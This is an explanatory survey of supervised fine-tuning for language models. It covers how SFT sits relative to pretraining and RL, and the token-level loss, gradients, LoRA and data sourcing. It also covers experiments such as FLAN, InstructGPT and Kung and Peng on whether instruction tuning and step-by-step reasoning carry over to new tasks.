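# Supervised fine-tuning of language models: how it teaches instruction following and where it falls short in multi-step reasoning

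## Background: base models, fine-tuning and reasoning in steps

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training of a language model that already predicts text well. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses they want, and adjust the model to give those responses a higher probability. The model thus learns to imitate what a person or another model wrote. Developers use SFT to make models follow instructions and to make them solve problems that take several steps, such as a proof or a long calculation. Only the demonstrations differ between the two uses.

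### Tokens, pretraining and the base model

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. For example, the software that prepares text for GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer" and converts each piece into a number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "I like to eat", "bread" should have a high probability and "rocks" a low one. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The same loop produces essays, computer programs and answers to arithmetic problems. It never deletes a token, so everything the model has written stays in the text and affects what comes next.

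The probabilities come from pretraining. At every position in a very large collection of text, the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that follows. It then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. The text itself supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it and the collections can be enormous. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained the largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Most of the computing went into this stage. A model that has had no other training is called a base model.

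A base model is fluent and has absorbed a lot of knowledge, but it treats a prompt as the beginning of a document. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". This is a sensible prediction, because if the line comes from a list of requests, the next line is probably another request. OpenAI saw the same behaviour in GPT-3. Jan Leike, then a researcher there, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old. Leike said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

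When a base model fails to give a useful answer, it may well still contain the knowledge needed for one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, gives only the president's name and the dates of his two terms.

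Correctness is a separate problem. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks contain wrong answers on purpose. They found such passages in a public pretraining corpus, including a mistaken solution to a Bayesian inference problem. A base model that continues a multiple-choice question with a wrong option, and then explains why it is wrong, has reproduced a real pattern. They conclude that nobody can assume a base model's output is a genuine attempt at the right answer. Even a weaker version of this conclusion matters for experiments on SFT, because when a model scores higher after tuning, part of the gain may come simply from the model now attempting the question.

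The distinction between base models and tuned ones has also become less clear. Hewitt and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were beginning to put instructions and responses into pretraining data, and the pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* include 159 gigabytes of SFT-style data. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on more carefully selected text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) describes a mid-training recipe in which a tenth of the tokens come from records of AI agents at work, laid out in a chat format. A base model from 2026 may therefore answer the tiramisu request with a recipe.

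### The usual order of training

Everything after these stages is called post-training, and SFT usually comes first. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors to write responses to prompts, some from the contractors themselves and some from OpenAI's customers. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these prompts and their responses. This was instruction tuning, meaning SFT on many kinds of task, each stated as an instruction. Next, the contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses by predicting which ones people would prefer. Finally, the SFT model produced responses to 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them,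 and reinforcement learning (RL) made the high-scoring ones more probable.

In one line, RL of this kind looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that π itself has produced, and r(x, y) is the reward for it. E stands for the average over prompts and responses. The second term penalizes moving away from π₀, the model at the start of RL, which for InstructGPT was the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty because a model can otherwise drift towards text that scores well with the reward model but is poor.

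The reward can also come from automatic checks instead of human preferences. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on code the model writes. Training on such checks is called RL with verifiable rewards. Some developers also do without a reward model in preference training by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

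SFT and RL differ most in where the responses come from. In SFT, the responses are fixed before training starts, and training raises the probability of each of their tokens, regardless of what the model would have written. The RL dataset for InstructGPT contained only prompts, because the model supplied the responses during training. Researchers call responses on-policy if the model being trained produced them and off-policy if they came from any other source. Unlike plain SFT, RL trains the model on its own attempts, including bad ones, and can make a response less probable. But if every attempt at a problem fails the check, RL with verifiable rewards has no success to reinforce, whereas SFT can still train the model on a demonstrated solution it would never have found.

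SFT has since grown much larger. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) begins with SFT on 9.01 million samples, nearly 700 times the number of prompts used in the first InstructGPT stage. It follows this with three stages of RL for reasoning, coding and instruction following, three more for tool use, and finally RL from human feedback. SFT is still small compared with pretraining. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 330 billion tokens in SFT, about 2 per cent of its pretraining total. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), all of InstructGPT's fine-tuning took less than 2 per cent of the compute and data used in pretraining.

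The order also varies. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made RL for reasoning famous, went through SFT, RL, SFT and RL again; according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), its developers built the second SFT dataset from the best responses of the model after RL. The K2 Team put RL first for its largest model. It trained five specialists by RL, merged them into one model, and then used SFT to fill remaining gaps, such as familiarity with certain agent software. One of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), a version of the open model OLMo 3, had RL directly on the base model and no SFT. It is therefore hard to tell from a finished model what SFT contributed. The more useful experiments compare the same base model after SFT and after some other training.

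### Reasoning in steps

A problem requires multi-step reasoning when later steps in its solution depend on intermediate results from earlier ones. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gives a simple example. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? The first step, 23 − 20 = 3, gives the number needed for the second, 3 + 6 = 9.

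The researchers put a solved problem about tennis balls before this question. The model replied 27 when the solved problem gave only its answer, but when the solved problem also showed its steps, the model wrote out the subtraction and addition and got 9. Intermediate steps written before the final answer are called a chain of thought. They help because the model predicts each next piece of text from everything written so far, including its own output. Once it has written the 3, only a one-step sum remains. Errors carry forward in the same way. If the model had written 4 instead, it could have added 6 correctly and still answered 10 apples.

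Two short sums make a very small chain of thought. Recent reasoning models write long ones, which also contain checks, dead ends and corrections. In SFT for reasoning, the demonstration includes all of this. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), defines the target response as a rationale followed by an answer. The model has to imitate both, and much depends on every step of the rationale being correct, because one false line may invalidate a proof, whereas a recipe with a clumsy sentence is still usable.

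### Where the demonstrations run out

Test cases are in distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, for example new cafeteria problems from the same collection. They are out of distribution when they differ from the training data in some stated way. This depends on which training data is meant. Hewitt and colleagues observe that if researchers fine-tune a model on poems and then ask it for recipes, the request is out of distribution for the fine-tuning but not for the pretraining, which included plenty of recipes. Below, both terms refer to the fine-tuning data unless the text states otherwise.

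Dataset coverage is the range of tasks, step combinations, situations and wordings in the demonstrations. It can fall short in four ways, all of which the apple example can illustrate.

The first gap is in combining familiar steps in new ways. Suppose some demonstrations show subtraction followed by addition, while others show multiplication followed by division. A problem that needs all four operations in a row uses only familiar steps, but the model has never had to chain all four together.

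Fine-tuning only on correct demonstrations also does not show a model how to notice its own mistakes and recover from them. During training, the model predicts each step from correct earlier steps, but in use it predicts each step from whatever it has already written. If it writes 23 − 20 = 4, it is in a situation that no demonstration contains. Yu and colleagues list this problem, called exposure bias, among the limits of plain SFT. Long chains of thought that include corrections cover some of these situations, though the mistakes they correct are usually not the model's own.

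The rules and wording of a problem can also change. If the cafeteria counts in base eight, 3 + 6 is 11, and a model that writes 9, as it would in base ten, has used a digit that does not exist in base eight. A change of wording is milder, such as an added sentence about the price of pears that is irrelevant to the answer.

Finally, the subject may differ from the one in training. A model that learned to write out its steps on arithmetic word problems may be asked about a legal dispute or a medical diagnosis. These also require intermediate conclusions, but they draw on other knowledge, and a correct step looks quite different.

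In practice, the gaps overlap. A longer problem is a new combination of steps and also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so we cannot tell which gap caused a drop in scores on longer problems from the drop alone. An experiment has to separate the gaps, for example by checking individual steps or giving the model a correct first half of the solution.

Instruction datasets have gaps in coverage too, since neither 13,000 prompts nor 9 million can include everything people ask for. Yet instruction-tuned models follow many kinds of request that appear nowhere in the demonstrations, while models trained with SFT on written-out reasoning solve some new problems and fail on others that seem no less similar to the training examples. This difference needs explaining, because the training procedure is the same in both cases and the base model often is too.

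## What the training does to the model, token by token

Suppose the prompt in a demonstration is the cafeteria problem and the response is "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9." The training software first turns the prompt and response into a single sequence of tokens.

### Formatting the demonstration

A base model processes one continuous text, so developers use a chat template to mark where the prompt ends and the response begins. Hewitt and colleagues used a very simple one: a token for the beginning of the sequence, a tag for the user, the instruction, a tag for the assistant, the response, and a token for the end. The wording of the tags made little difference; they reached the same conclusions with "A" and "B" as the tags. Using the same template in training and in use matters more, because in use the software writes everything through the assistant's tag and the model continues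 from there. Roitman (2026) warns in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that using a template other than the model's own lowers quality.

Newer templates have more parts. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centred models built on K2-Horizon, whose template has separate turns for system instructions, the user, the assistant and results from tools such as web search. A tag at the start of the assistant's turn selects either a long chain of thought or a direct answer.

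The model is trained to predict only some of these tokens. In the usual practice, called loss masking, it processes the prompt but is not trained to predict it. The Jais 3 developers masked the system, user and tool turns and trained on every assistant turn. They also masked the tag that opens the chain of thought, because the template supplies it when the model is in use. They did train on the tag that closes it, so that the model learns when to stop reasoning and start answering. They also trained on the end token, so that the model learns to stop generating text.

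Masking also lets developers include bad text in the training data without training the model to produce it. For some of the conversations in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA deliberately included mediocre assistant replies in the earlier turns and trained only on the last reply. This trains the model to give a good reply after a poor one.

Whether to mask the prompt completely is still an open question. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that a small weight on prompt tokens helped when the training responses were short. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tried 35 combinations of prompt and response weights on each of 15 pairings of a base model with a dataset. Full masking with full weight on the response never gave the best average score, and the best combination beat it by 6.55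 per cent on average. That figure probably overstates the benefit of other weights, because they chose the best of 35 settings by its benchmark scores, and more than half of the gains were below 3 per cent. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a small Turkish model trained with a weight of 0.2 on prompt tokens. The choice matters less for long chains of thought, because the prompt is a small part of the text.

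### The loss and its gradient

The model receives the whole sequence at once. At each position, it computes probabilities for the next token from the earlier tokens of the demonstration. Even if it assigns "4" a higher probability than "3" after "23 − 20 =", its next prediction uses the correct "3". Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training fast because the model can predict every position in parallel instead of generating the response one token at a time, but it also causes exposure bias.

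The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the response:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the response, θ stands for the model's parameters, and the sum runs over the response tokens only. The logarithm is natural. For example, suppose the model gives the tokens of a three-token response probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product, 0.36, is the probability that the model would write exactly this response. The loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.02, which is −log 0.36. Most of the loss comes from the token with probability 0.5. If training raised that probability to 0.8, the loss would fall to 0.55.

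To see how training does this, we need to look one step before the probabilities. The network first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss at one position is therefore −z_target + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative with respect to each logit, the gradient, is very simple:

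- for the target token, p − 1
- for every other token, p

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. The target's gradient is negative, so its logit rises, and all the others fall. Suppose the model has reached "23 − 20 =" and gives the right digit a probability of 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a vocabulary of four tokens, whereas most of the Jais 3 models have about 250,000. The last column shows the probabilities after subtracting the gradient from the logits once.

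| Next token | Probability | Gradient on its logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (target) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.09 |

Training pushes the most probable wrong answer down the most, because its gradient depends on its probability and not on whether it is actually wrong. If the second token had been "three", a good way to continue, it would have received the same gradient of +0.5. The size of the push also depends on how well the model already predicts the target. When the target's probability is 0.2, its gradient is −0.8, but at 0.99 it is only −0.01, so the model learns little from tokens it already predicts well.

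### From gradients to a changed model

Real training cannot set the logits directly. It works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affected them, and then moves every parameter by a small amount:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

∇L is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The optimisers developers use in practice also adjust the step for each parameter. The same parameters produce the model's predictions for all text, so a step taken for the cafeteria problem also changes its responses to other prompts. SFT can therefore improve or worsen answers to questions outside the training data.

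Developers keep the weight updates small by using a low learning rate. Roitman gives a typical rate of 0.00002 for SFT, a fifteenth of the typical rate for pretraining. In *Jais 3*, the peak rate ranges from 0.00001 for the largest model to 0.00008 for the smallest. The rate climbs to this peak over the first 2 per cent of training steps, then declines to a tenth of it.

Each step averages over a batch of demonstrations. Since their lengths vary, the software packs several into one long sequence to avoid wasting computation on empty space. The Jais 3 developers used sequences of 131,072 tokens, never split a conversation, and blocked the model from using one conversation to predict another. Each batch held 32 of these sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens. One pass through the data, called an epoch, took 9,732 steps.

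The number of epochs varies a lot. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports training for two to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. The Hebrew models in *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) were trained for ten epochs on instruction data, then five on reasoning data.

The loss often changes little during SFT. For the largest Jais 3 model, the average loss per token was 0.61 over the first 5 per cent of the steps and 0.53 over the last 5 per cent. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the response tokens therefore rose from 0.54 to 0.59. The model had already seen chat-formatted data before SFT, which helps to explain the low initial loss. An average over billions of tokens can also hide large changes at a few important positions, such as the first word of a reply or the end token.

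So far every parameter has been free to change. This is full fine-tuning, and it needs a lot of memory, because the optimiser keeps records for each parameter. Roitman puts the requirement at 560 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

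W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. With r = 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The constant α controls the size of the change. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the base model when training begins. After training, developers can merge BA into W, so the model needs no extra computation when it is used. The loss and the gradient on the logits are the same as before, but the parameters can change in only a limited number of directions.

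LoRA's limits seem to matter more for reasoning than for conversation. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models with around 7 billion parameters each. LoRA and full fine-tuning produced very similar models overall, but full fine-tuning did better on mathematics that required a lot of reasoning, and LoRA did slightly better on open-ended questions. Most of these runs used only 1,000 examples, so the gap could be different with millions.

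### What the loss rewards

The loss does not depend on whether the answer is right. If an annotator had written "23 − 20 = 4", the same formula would have raised the probability of "4". Training also does not reward a correct solution that is worded differently from the demonstration. If the demonstration says "The answer is 9" and the model gives a higher probability to "She has 9 apples", training makes the model's wording less likely.

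An error in a demonstration does not always do harm. Yu and colleagues cite experiments in which chains of thought paraphrased by a language model gave better results than manually written ones, even when the paraphrases contained errors. Evidently, a model can learn a useful way of working from text with some wrong steps. Error-free text can also teach a bad one, as the ufakzeka-1 developers found. They taught arithmetic as written-out working, and at one point changed the data so that the final answer would be a copy of the last number in the working. The model learned to treat the working as optional, and they undid the change.

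*Olmo 3* reports that after SFT, training the model further on chains of thought from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made its performance worse. The developers then paired the same kind of response with much worse ones from a smaller Qwen model and used the pairs for DPO, which improved the results. The model could therefore still learn from the stronger responses when they were contrasted with worse ones, even though imitating them no longer helped.

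The loss also gives every token equal weight, regardless of how much it matters. In the cafeteria response, "The" counts as much as "9", although a wrong digit ruins the solution and a different opening word doesn't affect it. Routine words are usually easy to predict and so produce only small pushes, which corrects for this a little. But an arbitrary choice of wording can be as hard to predict as the result of a calculation. If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the "So" that opens a sentence and 0.2 to the digit that decides the answer, both targets get the same push.

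When the software averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, long responses dominate it. If one response has 10,000 tokens and another has 10, the short one makes up about 0.1 per cent of the loss. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that this made NVIDIA's model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The developers restored the lost performance with a second stage of SFT that averaged within each conversation first, so that both responses in the example would count equally. Other methods change the weights of individual tokens. Yu and colleagues survey many such losses, including one that ignores the chain of thought and counts only the final answer, and some that come from interpreting SFT as RL with a distorted reward.

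There is another way to describe what the loss does, which applies to whole responses. Treat the demonstrations as samples from a distribution, written "data" below, that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The average loss then splits into two parts:

average loss = H(data) + KL(data ‖ model)

The entropy, H(data), measures how unpredictable the demonstrations are, and training cannot change it. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as minimising the second part, the forward KL divergence, which is the average of log(data(y|x) / model(y|x)) over responses from the data. It becomes very large if the data contain a response to which the model assigns almost no probability. Probability that the model assigns to responses outside the data increases the loss only by leaving less for the responses in the data.

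For example, suppose half of the demonstrators solve a problem by method A and half by method B. One model uses A 99 per cent of the time and B 1 per cent. Another uses each method 35 per cent of the time and writes nonsense in the remaining 30 per cent. Most people would prefer the first model because it always gives a valid solution. But its forward KL divergence is 1.61, compared with 0.36 for the second, so the second model has the lower loss.

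The reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ data), averages over the model's own responses and ranks the two models the other way. It is 0.64 for the first model and infinite for the second, because the second model's nonsense never appears in the data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* uses this reverse form in a stage after SFT, in which the model writes its own responses and specialised teacher models score each token. The penalty in the earlier RL formula also uses this direction.

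Forward KL therefore pushes the model to give some probability to everything in the data, including minority styles, unnecessary detours and mistakes. A model with enough capacity could do this by matching the data exactly, but one that can't has to spread its probability, and some of it will land on responses that nobody demonstrated. But most datasets have just one response per prompt, so the model that fits them best would recite that response every time, which is one reason to stop after a few epochs. *Olmo 3* partly avoids this by including up to 16 different responses to some prompts.

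### Where the demonstrations come from

The loss is computed the same way for good and bad demonstrations, so the people who build the dataset have to make sure the demonstrations are good. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote demonstrations by hand. Other early datasets reused existing material. LIMA's 1,000 examples come mostly from question-and-answer sites and how-to articles, though some were written specially. The FLAN collection rephrases older research datasets as instructions, so a reading-comprehension test becomes a request to answer a question about a passage.

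Today most training responses come from other language models. Training one model to match another's outputs is called distillation, and the model being matched is the teacher. For *Olmo 3*, the teachers were mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which both write long chains of thought. NVIDIA's data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* include 3.7 million mathematics samples from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.5 million programming samples from GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model. People still write some of the prompts, particularly where models do badly. Native Arabic speakers wrote 1,392 prompts for Jais 3 with misspellings, mixed dialects, false premises and moral dilemmas, and a model then produced variants of them.

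Teacher models make mistakes too, so developers filter their output. In rejection sampling, they sample many responses and keep only those that pass a check. NVIDIA, for example, compiled each candidate graphics-processor program, tested its numerical results, measured its speed and kept the fastest correct one. This kind of filtering tests whether at least the final result is correct, which the loss does not.

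A response can pass the test and still be a bad example. NVIDIA also removed records in which coding agents changed a program without running the tests or kept undoing their own edits, because a model trained on them would learn these habits along with the solution.

When no program can check an answer, developers often use another model to judge it, which is less reliable. For questions on religion and regional politics, the Jais 3 developers first used a single judge, which approved only 38.9 per cent of the responses and flagged more than 10,000 factual errors. They then required two judges from different model families to agree. This guards against the quirks of one judge, though both can still be wrong about the same fact.

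Recent datasets vary greatly in size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the predecessor of Olmo 3. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe that continues with several kinds of RL, and *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a very small model meant to run on users' devices.

| Report | Date | Demonstrations | Main source of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | January 2025 | 939,104 in the larger mixture | Existing instruction datasets and synthetic data |
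| *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | 2.27 million | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| *ufakzeka-1* | September 2026 | 154,506 | Several large commercial models |
| *Turing LLM Post-Training* | October 2026 | 5.27 million | Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for mathematics and code, about half the total |
| *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* | November 2026 | 3.16 million | Open datasets and targeted synthetic data |
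| *Jais 3* | November 2026 | 22.2 million | Gemma, Qwen and MiniMax models for the new datasets |

These counts are only roughly comparable, because a demonstration can be a one-line reply or a coding session with dozens of turns. The Jais 3 examples average about 1,800 tokens, and the MNN-Pocket examples about 580. A quarter of the Jais 3 tokens repeat mid-training data, which the developers included to protect abilities the model already had.

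A dataset's size and subject may matter less than how well its demonstrations suit the model. Harada and colleagues measured each dataset's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) under the base model. Datasets with lower perplexity, meaning text to which the base model already assigned fairly high probability, tended to produce larger gains. Perplexity also predicted the gains better than similarity between the training data and the test did. This is surprising, since probable tokens produce small gradients. However, the comparison covers only ten datasets, which also differ in style, quality and response length, so low perplexity may just be correlated with other features that make a demonstration useful.

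## How instruction following carries over to new tasks

To test whether instruction tuning carries over to new kinds of task, researchers have to keep at least one kind of task out of the training data entirely. Testing on new examples of a familiar task is not enough, because a model trained to classify one set of film reviews will probably be able to classify another.

### The FLAN experiment

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind at Google. They sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or natural language inference, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that stated the task as an instruction. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that a dataset of labelled film reviews also produced requests to write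 a review. Where a task had a fixed set of answers, the prompt listed them.

The base model had 137 billion parameters. To test it on one cluster, the researchers fine-tuned it on the others, so each test cluster needed its own fine-tuned model. They also left out closely related clusters. For instance, the model they tested on natural language inference was not fine-tuned on paraphrase datasets. They called the fine-tuned model FLAN.

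FLAN did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both models worked zero-shot, meaning that their prompts contained no solved examples. On 10 datasets, zero-shot FLAN beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. These counts slightly overstate the advantage an ordinary user would see, because they use the template that scored best on separate development data for each dataset, while an ordinary user writes an instruction only once. FLAN also beat its own untuned version, a 137-billion-parameter model, on most datasets, which is a better test of tuning because GPT-3 is a different base model.

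The exceptions were mostly tasks in which the model had to finish a sentence or paragraph. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that involved common-sense reasoning or working out what a pronoun refers to. A base model already continues text, so an instruction to do so adds little.

Wei and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gains. They held out three clusters of tasks and increased the number of training clusters from one to seven. The average score on the held-out clusters rose and had not levelled off at seven. Only the sentiment cluster added almost nothing. They also trained two versions without instructions. One received bare pairs such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court.", and the other received the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did much worse on held-out tasks, so training on many tasks was not enough without instructions.

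Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it for those with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

This last result is now out of date. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, got large gains on unseen tasks from a model with only 770 million parameters, though they questioned what the gains meant. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80 per cent on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. *STAIF* (2026) reports an average of 92.0 per cent on IFEval for a model with 8 billion parameters, about the same as Google's Gemini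 2.5. Most of these small models have had other training after SFT, so their scores are not due to SFT alone. The models are also much weaker in some languages. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), the tuned version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scores 65.1 per cent in English but averages 26.1 per cent over 14 Indic languages.

### From academic tasks to users' requests

FLAN's tasks came from academic research, which favours questions with answers that are easy to score. But when contractors sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers for Ouyang and colleagues, about 57 per cent asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 per cent were classification or question answering.

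The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, and separately on about a million from T0, a similar collection. The contractors compared these models with the one trained on InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations. They preferred the FLAN version's output only 29.8 per cent of the time and the T0 version's 26.8 per cent. The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, but they came through the same service as many of the training prompts, which helped the model trained on demonstrations. The result therefore mainly shows the importance of coverage, since thousands of examples of what people ask for helped more than a million examples of the tasks researchers use to measure models.

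Preference training improved the model further. The contractors preferred the final InstructGPT model to the SFT model 73.4 per cent of the time. GPT-3 with well-chosen examples in its prompt ranked below the SFT model, and plain GPT-3 ranked last. But the later stages also used human rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, so the comparison does not show how well SFT would have done with the same amount of human work.

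The final model could also do tasks that were very rare in its fine-tuning data. It summarised code, answered questions about code, and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though more than 96 per cent of the data was in English. The researchers tried these tasks by hand and did not score the results. They noted that GPT-3 could do the same tasks with more careful prompting, so the tuning seems to have made existing abilities easier to use.

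Developers soon turned from human demonstrations to distillation. Alpaca, an open model from 2023, was trained on 52,000 instructions paired with responses from an OpenAI model. Models now also write the programs that check whether a response follows its instructions. *Rufus-Air* built data for reinforcement learning from handwritten instructions that each contained one constraint, such as a length limit. A large Qwen model expanded these into instructions with two to six constraints and wrote a short program to test each constraint.

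### Format or meaning?

Kung and Peng suspected that models could get much of the gain on unseen tasks without using the instructions' meaning. To test this, they used a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and some solved examples, and trained the same model on original and altered versions of the definitions and examples.

One experiment removed nearly everything from the task definitions. Classification tasks kept only the list of permitted labels, and tasks that call for free text kept nothing. For example, a definition that had asked the model to choose which of two sentences makes a story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." Models trained and tested this way did almost as well as models given full definitions.

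In another experiment, they kept the definition but replaced the solved example with one that had a wrong answer in the right format. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task. With 200, the models trained on correct solved examples were slightly better.

Picking a permitted label at random would get 42.6 per cent of the classification questions right. The untuned model got 12.8 per cent, largely because only 27 per cent of its answers were permitted labels. After training on a single example per task, 97 per cent of its answers were permitted and 43 per cent were right. Nearly all of this gain could come from learning to answer in the right format. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52 per cent, so the later gain needs another explanation.

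This is a strong reason for caution about benchmark scores, but it does not show that tuned models ignore instructions. The models with reduced definitions still saw two correct examples of the task, and the models with a wrong example still had the full definition, so each had another way to work out the task. FLAN's zero-shot prompts had no solved examples, and in that setting removing the instructions did hurt performance. Format also explains less of FLAN's advantage over GPT-3 on classification, because GPT-3 was scored by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers and so couldn't lose points for writing something else.

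Kung and Peng's test of Alpaca supports the same conclusion. When they reduced the task definitions at test time, its score for overlap with a reference answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on free-text tasks, even though the prompt still contained a solved example. Its classification score fell by only 3.4 points. They tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters.

It is easier to tell whether a model has learned the meaning of instructions or just their format when the instruction is the only clue to the task. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained very small networks to apply a replacement rule to a string of letters. Given "mississippi" and the rule that "iss" becomes "art", the correct output is "martissippi". Knowing the format doesn't help, because the output depends on the rule. The researchers kept the training set at a million examples and varied how many different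 rules it contained. With fewer than 300 rules, the networks failed on new rules, no matter how many examples of each rule they had seen. With more than 1,000, they applied new rules well.

The rules also had to be of different kinds. Networks trained only on rules with heavily repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", did not learn to apply less regular ones. Mixing several restricted kinds of rule helped, as long as there were enough rules. Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained model, to apply rules of algebra. The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 are specific to the string task and are a poor guide to how many instructions a chatbot needs. But the string experiment shows that a model trained only to imitate examples can apply an instruction it has never seen.

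Stability across paraphrases of an instruction is useful in a product, but it is weak evidence that a model responds to the instruction's meaning. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed wording in each run, and then measured how much their scores varied across paraphrases. The variation fell by 54 to 71 per cent in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It did not clearly change in the 8-billion-parameter model, which had varied much less to begin with. A model would become less sensitive to wording even if it had only learned to do this one task whatever the instruction said.

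### Which demonstrations help

Although FLAN's 62 datasets are varied, training on samples from them made results worse on most benchmarks in the study of 1,070 models by Harada and colleagues. Samples from Alpaca and UltraChat, another general collection of conversations, improved results on most benchmarks. The exception for FLAN was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that was itself part of the FLAN sample. The researchers used only a few of FLAN's question-answering, reading and sentence-completion datasets, so the result does not show that the full mixture is poor training data. Many of these tasks have very short answers, which are probably a poor fit for newer benchmarks of conversation and mathematics.

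Training three base models on 20,000 examples gave no consistent advantage over training them on 1,000 from the same dataset. A dataset that helped one base model could do little for another, although models from the same family responded similarly.

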